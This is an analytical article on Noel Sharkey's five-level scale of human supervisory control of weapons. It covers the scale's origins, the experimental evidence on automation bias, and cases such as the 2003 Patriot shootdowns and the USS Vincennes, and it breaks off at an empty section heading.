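# Noel Sharkey's five levels of human supervisory control of weapons

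## The five levels and the reasoning behind them

Noel Sharkey's five levels of human supervisory control classify weapon systems by how much of an attack a person decides and how much a computer program decides. At level 1, a person thinks about each target before starting the attack. At level 2, a program offers a list of targets. At level 3, it proposes a single target for a person to approve, and at level 4, it attacks unless a person objects in time. At level 5, the program picks the target and attacks with no human involvement. Sharkey, a roboticist and emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield, published the scale in 2014, the year states held their first informal UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

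Sharkey came to the subject as both a scientist and a campaigner. He chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which he founded at Sheffield in September 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. ICRAC wants a ban on autonomous weapons. In its *Closing statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), delivered at a UN meeting in Geneva, it urged states to consider an absolute and pre-emptive prohibition, with possible allowances for purely defensive systems. Sharkey's scale supports that campaign, but its parts come from an older and less partisan literature on how people work with automated machines.

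Governments had by then promised human control without saying what it involved. Sharkey quoted two of these promises in a talk summary printed in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), a meeting report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A US Department of Defense directive of 2012 called for "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force", and a British minister told the House of Lords in 2013 that weapons would "always be under human control". In *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), Sharkey and Brehm objected that "human control" and "in the loop" could describe a person who merely presses a button to start an attack, or one who programmed the weapon before the mission began. (Maya Brehm was a consultant for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons.) Sharkey's scale instead describes who does what.

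Supervisory control means controlling a machine through a computer that carries out or proposes actions while a human directs, monitors or intervenes. Sharkey and Brehm point out that almost all modern weapons already work this way, so the presence of a computer does not show how much control a human has.

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must keep more than nominal control over the use of force. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* applies the phrase to the selection and engagement of targets, which lawyers call a weapon's critical functions. Sharkey used the phrase when he presented his levels in May 2014 to the first meeting on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*,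 many delegations there thought the concept could be useful and others wanted more study. Amoroso and Tamburrini later wrote in *Filling the Empty Box* that the phrase had gained acceptance across the spectrum of opinion. But Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, still found many seemingly divergent versions of the concept. Sharkey's scale, with the conditions he attached to it, is one proposal for what the standard should require.

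### The scale and its wordings

The scale is best known from Sharkey's book chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016). According to its published summary, the levels reframe discussion of autonomy in terms of supervisory control, so that command and responsibility are easier to trace. The detail below comes from the shorter texts of 2014 and 2018, mainly Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a four-page paper he wrote for the UN talks of April 2018.

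| Level | Sharkey and Brehm, February 2014 | Sharkey, April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Human engages with and selects a target and initiates any attack" | "a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack" |
| 2 | "Program suggests alternative targets and human chooses which to attack" | Same in substance, with "a list of targets" in place of "alternative targets" |
| 3 | "Program selects target and human must approve before attack" | Same in substance |
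| 4 | "Program selects target and human has restricted time to veto" | Same in substance |
| 5 | "Program selects target and initiates attack without human involvement" | Same |

The wording of Level 1 changed within weeks. By the end of March 2014, when Sharkey spoke at the Red Cross meeting in Geneva, the definition already used the verb "deliberates" for what the human does. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2014) lists government experts from 21 states and 13 individual experts as participants, so diplomats met this version early. Sharkey and Brehm had demanded the same thing in February, when they called for "engaged human control", meaning that the person had to take an active mental part in the attack and have time to deliberate. The new verb moved this demand from the commentary into the definition. It also removed an ambiguity, since soldiers use "engage" to mean "attack".

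The change matters for cases like that of a soldier who, without help from any program, fires at a shape in the dark within a second of seeing it. He would arguably be at level 1, the top of the scale, under the February wording, but he fits no level under the later wording because he chose the target himself and did not deliberate.

Sharkey tightened level 1 again in May 2018 in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report on German policy he wrote with Amoroso, Sauer and two others. In this version, the human deliberates before "any and every attack", so a single deliberation cannot authorize a series of strikes. The report offers the levels as a basis for discussion rather than as absolutes.

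### The ten-level ancestor

Amoroso and colleagues trace the scale to a much older one with ten levels. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate remote vehicles and mechanical arms under water, for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. In a typical example of supervisory control from that period, an operator records the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, a computer moves the arm through them, and the operator watches and can take the control stick at any time. The ten levels, in paraphrase, describe how much of the work can pass from the operator to the computer.

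| Sheridan and Verplank's level | Who does what | Closest of Sharkey's levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human makes every decision and hands over only the execution | Level 1 |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Level 2 |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the human may ignore | Level 2 |
| 4 | The computer picks one action, which the human may or may not carry out | Level 3 |
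| 5 | The computer picks one action and carries it out if the human approves | Level 3 |
| 6 | The computer picks one action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | Level 4 |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | Level 5 |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks | Level 5 |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report | Level 5 |
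| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Level 5 |

The right-hand column roughly matches Sharkey's levels to Sheridan and Verplank's ten based only on their wording, and the matching comes from neither source. Four of the ten levels match Sharkey's level 5 because they differ mainly in what the human learns afterwards. That information is useful when a robot arm has dropped a bolt, but after a missile strike it comes too late to help the people who were hit.

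Sharkey's level 4 is the least close to Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Their human has "plenty of time" to stop the machine, while Sharkey's has "restricted time to veto", a phrase that matches a revision of the ten levels published by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in 2000. The difference matters, since Sharkey argues against level 4 largely because it rushes the operator, and much of his argument would not apply to a system that gave the operator an hour to veto.

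The undersea scale also has a different purpose. It describes degrees of automation without ruling any out, so an engineer can pick whichever suits the task. Sharkey judges whether each level is acceptable, which requires a theory of what the human is there to do.

### Why deliberation

Sharkey's theory starts from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. In his ICRC summary he argued that many of these decisions are subjective, and that weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes the deliberative reasoning of an experienced commander. He credited computers with calculation, searching large data sets and fast routine responses. He credited people with judgement, reasoning about their own reasons, and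 applying varied experience to novel situations, which can arise in war in very large and perhaps infinite numbers. Parts of that list have dated, such as his placing "perceiving patterns" on the human side, but his argument depends only on the narrower claim that a human who is in the loop to supply judgement adds little without a chance to exercise it.

The guidelines divide human thinking into two kinds, which Sharkey equates with the "System 1" and "System 2" of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Automatic reasoning is fast and effortless and settles on an answer without looking for alternatives. People use it to ride a bicycle or play tennis. Deliberative reasoning, which people use for diplomatic decisions, is slow and effortful. It draws on attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly can easily disrupt it. Automatic reasoning always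 starts first, and overriding it requires the same attention and memory that stress and haste take away.

Sharkey then names four weaknesses of automatic reasoning that matter for targeting. First, it neglects ambiguity and suppresses doubt, so an observer treats a possible target as a legitimate one. Second, it invents causes and intentions to join fragments into a story, so an observer mistakes people loading muckrakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. Third, it is biased to believe and confirm, so a person thinking automatically will probably accept a target that a computer suggests. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and to ignore, or not look for, evidence against it. Fourth, it uses only the evidence in view and doesn't account for what might be missing. In Sharkey's example, an observer takes a man firing a rifle for a hostile fighter, when a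 quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats.

The four weaknesses are tendencies, but the guidelines at times state them as certainties, as when automatic reasoning "will be certain" that an ambiguous target is legitimate. The guidelines also take most of them from Kahneman's general account of the mind rather than from studies of people operating weapons. The argument depends on whether judging a target is more like tennis or diplomacy. Sharkey grants that fast thinking is essential and works well for practised tasks, and a defender of faster systems could reply that trained operators have practised this one. He would have to answer that legitimacy depends on context that changes from one attack to the next, so practice with earlier targets does not carry over reliably. That seems right for the wolf and the goats, but it is much less clear for an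 incoming mortar shell, and Sharkey's later work makes an exception there.

### The verdict on each level

At Level 1, "the ideal", the operator knows the target area, can react to changes, takes an active part in the decision, and has time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might hurt. Amoroso and colleagues concede that this is often difficult, but ask commanders to aim for it whenever possible.

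Level 2 "could be acceptable", provided that the operator deliberates about whether any target on the list is lawful, not just which is best. Sharkey and Brehm had added that the operator should be able to choose the target whose attack is likely to cause the least civilian harm. An operator who is distracted or short of time could approve an illegitimate target, and a ranked list is worse, because automation bias makes the operator more likely to choose the top entry.

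The guidelines reject level 3 on the grounds that when a program proposes a single target, operators come to trust it and stop looking for contrary evidence. Their main evidence is an experiment with a control interface for Tomahawk missiles.

The time limit at level 4 makes all four weaknesses worse, and the guidelines cite aircraft that American Patriot missile batteries shot down by mistake. Sharkey also has a legal objection, which does not depend on psychology. Under humanitarian law, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so doubt or a moment's inattention results in an attack.

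Level 5 is unacceptable because it describes an autonomous weapon, and the guidelines allow no exception. A month later, Amoroso and colleagues, including Sharkey, did allow one for defensive systems that shoot down incoming shells and missiles when there is no time for a human to intervene. They set strict conditions: the system may fire only at munitions, its design must make it nearly impossible to use against other targets, and people must watch it constantly and be able to shut it off quickly.

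The guidelines close with five necessary conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. have full awareness of the context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate on the target, on whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and on the incidental and accidental harm that might follow;
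5. have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

These conditions repeat the description of level 1 almost word for word, which makes level 1 the definition of meaningful human control and explains why level 2 gets only conditional approval. All five concern the operator's time, information and attention, not who nominated the target. The test is whether the operator deliberates, and the level is at best a guide to how likely that is, because two systems at the same level can differ enormously in all three respects. At level 2, an analyst with two hours and a list of three buildings might satisfy every condition, while another with the same software and forty seconds per entry would satisfy hardly any.

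### The man with the rifle at each level

Sharkey uses the example of the man and the wolf only to illustrate missing evidence, but it can also illustrate all five levels. Suppose a drone's camera shows a man firing a rifle on a hillside, with the wolf and the goats just outside the picture.

At level 1, no person or computer has told the operator that the man is a target, so she has to work out what he is doing. With a few minutes and a camera she can turn, she has good reason to look at what he is shooting at. She sees that it is a wolf and holds fire. Without that time, or with a fixed camera, she may well misjudge him even if no computer has influenced her.

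At level 2, a program lists the man, a parked truck and a radio mast as possible targets. The operator can still spare him, but a list makes it easy to compare the entries with one another when there may be no lawful target among them. If the list ranks the man first, she also has to resist the influence of the ranking.

At level 3, the operator sees the man alone on the screen and is asked for approval. The goats are no further out of view than before, but her task is now to find a reason to refuse, and the picture contains none. She has to look for evidence that she has no particular reason to suspect exists.

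At level 4 the operator has, say, ten seconds to veto the attack. She may feel uneasy about the man being targeted and want to move the camera, but if she is still undecided when the time runs out, the attack goes ahead and kills him.

At level 5, the program matches the rifle fire to its target description and attacks. People may have thought hard about that description months earlier, but they weren't considering this particular man.

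### The unsettled place of level 3

Level 3 is the hardest of the five to classify, and Sharkey's own texts differ on whether it is acceptable. He and Brehm called it unacceptable in February 2014. In his ICRC summary of March 2014, he wrote that it "could be acceptable" given adequate time for deliberation. It was unacceptable again in the guidelines of April 2018. In May 2018, Amoroso, Sharkey and three colleagues repeated the warning about automation bias but still recommended that German law set level 3 as the minimum for the country's weapons, apart from the defensive exception. Compromise among the five authors may explain that recommendation, but Sharkey wrote the March 2014 summary alone.

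The wavering arises because nothing in the definition of level 3 breaks any of the conditions. Level 4 breaks the fourth condition by definition, if "restricted" means short, and level 5 has no operator to meet any condition. At level 3, a person who must approve a single target could, in principle, have an hour, a full view of the area and a button to abort. The flat rejection of level 3 therefore needs a further premise about behaviour, which experiments can test, that people who are shown one answer by a computer tend not to deliberate about it, even when they could.

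## Experiments on people advised by automated systems

Sharkey's evidence for this premise is the experiment with the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. In his 2018 guidelines, he wrote that operators "using Level 3 control" were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. But the participants weren't approving targets, and they always had several options.

### The Tomahawk experiment

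The Navy was designing a version of the missile that a controller could redirect in flight. It expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike and have some of them circle until a new target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft battery that had just begun transmitting. Someone would then have to choose quickly which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who was an engineer at MIT, and Stephanie Guerlain of the University of Virginia asked how much of that choice to give to a computer.

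The participants were 64 Virginia undergraduates from a class on human-machine interfaces, who trained for about an hour and a half. The interface was a sheet of paper with a grid listing missiles down the side and targets across the top. The column for the new target showed which missiles could reach it and how much time remained to redirect each one. Each student heard a scenario and circled a missile on the sheet while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch.

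Each student did this twice, once with the plain grid and once with a symbol next to each candidate missile. The darker the symbol, the better the missile suited the target, according to an algorithm that weighed flight time, priorities and how long the missile could keep circling. The symbols effectively ranked three candidates. For half of the students, the scenario with symbols also included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

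The students decided faster with the symbols (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001), whether or not the recommendation was right. The symbols made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = .222), but accuracy was significantly lower when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in forty).

Sharkey relies on that last comparison, which is weaker than it sounds. Anyone who gives a recommendation any weight will do better when it is right, so it would be more useful to compare wrong advice with no advice on the same problem. The students with wrong advice also had a harder problem, since they had to combine the grid with the extra intelligence, and some of them might have failed to do so even without any symbols. Cummings and Guerlain also used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired answers, although by their own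 description the right and the wrong advice went to different students.

The researchers wrote that the result did not establish cause and effect but suggested that the aid induced a bias. They left recommendations out of their next prototype, although the computer would still work out which missiles could reach the target.

In a study that Cummings and Guerlain cite, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots computer advice on handling ice in flight. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show pilots the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to them.

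### Which level the students were at

The students picked a missile for a target that had already been chosen, so the experiment did not test whether people notice that a proposed target is a civilian. They had a list in both conditions, and with the symbols the list was ranked, which is what Sharkey warns about at level 2. They never had to approve or refuse a single proposal, which is what the operator does at level 3.

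The numbering may explain part of the confusion. Cummings and Guerlain place the two conditions at levels 1 and 2 of a revised ten-level scale, while Cummings's 2004 conference paper on the same experiment places them at levels 3 and 4. At level 4 of that scale, the system makes a single suggestion, so someone who read only the 2004 paper could reasonably have taken the experiment for a test of Sharkey's level 3.

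Sharkey's 2018 citation is to a different article, Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), which discusses how interfaces can weaken people's sense of responsibility and mentions the 2004 paper only in passing. That error is minor, but there is a larger problem. If the Tomahawk result counts against any of Sharkey's levels, it counts against a version of level 2, which he is willing to accept under certain conditions.

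### Students in a simulated cockpit

An older aviation experiment comes closer to level 3. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simplified simulator. They had to use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point.

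Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, whereas students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one student followed none of them. On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

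This experiment supports Sharkey's premise better than the Tomahawk experiment does. The aid gave one instruction at a time, and the students could see the evidence against a bad instruction at a glance. But the joystick task needed nearly constant attention, and a gauge left the red zone by itself after ten seconds. The students were short of the time and attention that Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control require. Their errors are good evidence about busy operators but little evidence about an operator with an hour to spend on one target.

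Skitka's next study tested remedies for automation bias on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another learned that they had to. A third group learned about the bias and how to avoid it. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

Students followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. Those who had learned about automation bias followed 2.59, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to verify and 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member made a significant difference, and none of the remedies reduced the number of missed events. These results cast doubt on attempts to make level 3 safe by requiring operators to check or by adding a second signature. Accountability looks more promising. Cummings describes a later experiment,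 from 2000, in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required participants to justify their performance, and those participants made fewer errors of both kinds.

### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports the largest experiment with a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents saw pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was either extensively tested or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

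Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge corrects this. But respondents changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, not an AI.

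These rates include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence rather than error. The task was also hard for the public, which gave respondents good reason to take advice. With no time limit, the average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Respondents changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed from the easier ones in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, and they always came later.

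### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful respondent could see the right answer.

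Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested AI as for one still in testing.

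West Point cadets made this mistake less than half as often as their civilian peers. Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit the cadets' training in AI, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their regression gives this explanation little support, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they had accounted for attending West Point. Military training in general or the academy's selection of students might explain the gap. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and received a little course credit for it.

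The paper also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds, these figures seem to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so they are not evidence of widespread distrust of computers. The rates for wrong advice probably understate its influence, because respondents who had already made the same mistake as the aid had no answer to change.

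Both aircraft experiments also differ from level 3 in that respondents committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas at level 3 the program goes first. People may well find wrong advice easier to resist when they have their own view to defend. If so, asking operators to record their own assessment before they see the program's would be a simple safeguard, but neither experiment tested this by varying the order.

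### Deciding whether to strike

People can defer to worthless advice even after making their own judgment. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments in which participants identified enemies and civilian allies, then heard a robot's random opinion. Taking the robot's advice into account lowered their accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change "civilian ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. This is somewhat reassuring, since changing "ally" to "enemy" is the error that kills civilians, but at level 3 the program has already labelled the person a target, and the operator has to reject that label to spare a civilian.

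The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to approve a strike, a task much nearer to level 3. They approved more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends options to a human. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and they warn against relying heavily on a single study. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, posted the abstract of what is apparently the same study, according to which trust in military AI varies with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceive and the information the interface shows.

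This result is the most direct evidence against Sharkey's premise, but it doesn't refute it, because a person can be more suspicious of computers than of intelligence officers and still fail to spot a bad proposal from either. The result does undermine the idea that people defer to a computer because it is a computer, whatever the decision.

### What this means for level 3

These experiments don't justify rejecting level 3 outright. They give fair support to the claim that people often accept a wrong answer from a computer, particularly when they are busy. Sharkey's rejection depends on the stronger claim that people do so even when they have the time, information and attention to deliberate, and none of the experiments gave participants all three. Nor did any of them compare a single proposal with a list, so they provide no reason to think level 3 is worse than level 2. His position in March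 2014, that level 3 could be acceptable given enough time, fits this evidence better than his outright rejection of it in 2018.

The recent experiments may make level 3 look safer than it is. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Ten quick rounds with advice that is often wrong cannot reproduce the experience of an operator judging a proposal after approving two hundred good ones in a row. This limitation matters more as targeting software improves.

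The remedies tested so far also focus mostly on the individual. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace automation bias to the user, the design of the system, and the organisation's rules and training. They consider the problem tractable but accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error. An organisation that rewards operators for fast approvals could undo much of their training, and a survey of individuals at their own screens would not detect this effect.

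### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings draws a different conclusion from the same human weaknesses. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for *Technology and Society*, she calls meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". She thinks operators do not exercise meaningful control when they face time pressure, too much information and life-and-death choices. In her view, people control weapons best by deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

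She therefore proposes "meaningful human certification" at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it stays legitimate. At the design layer, manufacturers and armed forces must prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies targets better than humans would in similar circumstances. She would also end the policy that shields American weapons makers from liability for battlefield accidents.

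She says existing weapons already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, such as a building targeted by a Tomahawk missile, but not for moving or unexpected ones, because image recognition in 2019 was too unreliable. She argues that if a weapon ever proved better than humans with moving or unexpected targets, there would be an obligation to use it. Her argument would permit level 5, which Sharkey rules out.

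Two of Cummings's examples bear on her disagreement with Sharkey. In 1994 American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Sharkey and Cummings could both cite this as a case of hurried human judgement. The second example is awkward for both. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because planners working from faulty maps had the wrong coordinates for a warehouse and the review failed to catch the mistake. Such missions usually take days or weeks to plan, so there was time to deliberate, and people had approved the target at what Cummings calls the strategic layer. She says the line of accountability was at least clear.

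Sharkey's best answer to Cummings is his requirement that an operator be able to notice what has changed since the attack was planned. For example, a building that was a lawful target in the morning may be sheltering families by the afternoon. Cummings asks that a certified weapon adapt to changing battlefield conditions, but she concedes that engineers did not yet know how to test such systems for errors in unforeseen situations.

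## Evidence from weapons and targeting systems in use

Sharkey's example of failure at level 4 is the Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 eleven days apart, killing three airmen. The account comes from Cummings, who wrote in 2006 that the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. She and Sharkey both misdate the shootdowns to 2004. The official accounts suggest that only one of them was clearly a level 4 attack.

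### The Patriot shootdowns

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003 when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and a symbol on the battery crew's radar screen showed it coming directly at them. An electronic query to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should reply automatically with a code, got no response. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched.

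On this account a program selected the target and people fired, which is level 3. A minute is also six times as long as the ten seconds in Cummings's version. Both descriptions of the Patriot may be accurate, because its operators can change its mode. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, mention a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode that operators only monitor. Changing the mode can therefore move a battery from roughly level 3 to level 4.

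The second shootdown fits level 4 better. According to CNA (2018), an American research centre that analyses military operations, two F/A-18s were flying south on 2 April after bombing Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft had reported them as friendly, but the Patriot system did not connect that report with its own tracks and misclassified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the firing units into operating mode, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically. The operator had not examined the track before giving the order, or been following the available information, which included the friendly identification.

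More time would probably have saved the Tornado, which supports Sharkey's demand for time to deliberate. The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. It is less clear that more time would have saved the F/A-18, since the operator already had useful information and did not look at it.

The time limit was one fault among many. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, when they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The crew's training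 had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation blamed the failed IFF equipment for the misidentification and found that the battery crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. Cummings adds that the displays were confusing and often wrong.

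A person at level 1 with the same radar and the same silent IFF equipment might also have misidentified the Tornado. But once the software had classified the aircraft, the crew had to find a reason not to fire, and their training discouraged them from looking for one.

The strongest official support for Sharkey comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense. It concluded that running the Patriot largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, was poorly suited to the war in which it was used. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Software that mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would therefore have produced about as many false alarms as real ones. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

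The same board called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and it thought that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design. The case against level 4 therefore depends partly on whether other aircraft are flying among the missiles. The board also warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed, and its full report is classified.

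### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes may have trusted their computer too little when they mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, an automated air defence system, tracks aircraft and helps the crew to engage them. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

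Cummings blames the display for the controllers' belief that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing. The display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so in the middle of a battle the controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the rate in their heads or on scratch pads.

Heller, a professor of international law, cites the case twice in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller uses it once as an example of confirmation bias, because the captain had tentatively decided that the aircraft was hostile and discounted suggestions from the crew that it might be civilian. Heller also uses it as an example of undertrust, because operators ignored information from Aegis that the aircraft was climbing.

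These explanations can all be partly right, but they should be kept separate. A system can hold correct altitude data without identifying the aircraft to the crew as an airliner. A bad display is enough to explain why people misread the altitude, even if nobody distrusted the machine, but it doesn't explain why the captain discounted his own crew's doubts.

The Vincennes attack fits no level under Sharkey's later wording because the crew chose the target themselves, and nobody reports that a program proposed it. His conditions for human control explain the disaster much better than his levels do, since the crew lacked both time and clear information.

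### Weapons that react in seconds

Some defensive weapons leave operators almost no time to think. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and used Sharkey's five levels to describe the operator's role. These systems share a basic sequence. Radar detects an object, and a computer calculates its speed and trajectory. The system checks whether the object is inside a defended zone and, in some cases, whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The computer ranks the threats if there are several. A launcher or gun then fires.

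The Phalanx, a gun system that entered service in 1980, protects warships at short range and can defend bases on land. Israel's Iron Dome uses missiles to intercept incoming munitions over a wider area. Both have a human override, but Human Rights Watch, quoted by Bode and Watts, wrote that human involvement in such systems, "when it exists at all", consists of accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. In automatic mode, several comparable short-range weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it.

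The level of these weapons on the scale depends on how their owners use them. A British defence minister told Parliament in 2014 that a human had to authorise the Phalanx to fire, which would make it level 3 as Britain uses it. In automatic mode, where the operator supervises and can abort, it is level 4. Bode and Watts argue that the two levels can be much the same in practice, because someone who must approve a target at machine speed has little more than a brief chance to veto it.

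They are right that six seconds is too short for deliberation at either level, but the levels still differ in what happens if the operator freezes. At level 3 the ship may be lost to an incoming missile, while at level 4 an airliner may be shot down. Which default is safer depends on how likely friendly or civilian aircraft are to come within range.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has suggested that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, target munitions and can be overridden. CNA similarly lists air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify. CNA's description is reasonable for a gun that shoots at shells a few kilometres from a ship, but poor for longer-range air defence. Bode and Watts examine three airliners that such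 systems destroyed: an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian one over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one over Iran in 2020.

Bode and Watts also propose a condition that is missing from Sharkey's five levels, that the operator should understand how the system reaches its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. The Patriot cases show why, since a crew who knew that a descending aircraft could match the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile would have had a specific reason to doubt the symbol on their screen.

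Evidence about such systems is thin. Bode and Watts worked from public sources and caution that manufacturers may overstate or understate what a weapon does automatically. The rules for when crews may use each mode are often secret and can change during a conflict. A weapon's published features therefore show which levels it can work at, but seldom which one its crew was using on a given day.

### Software that recommends targets

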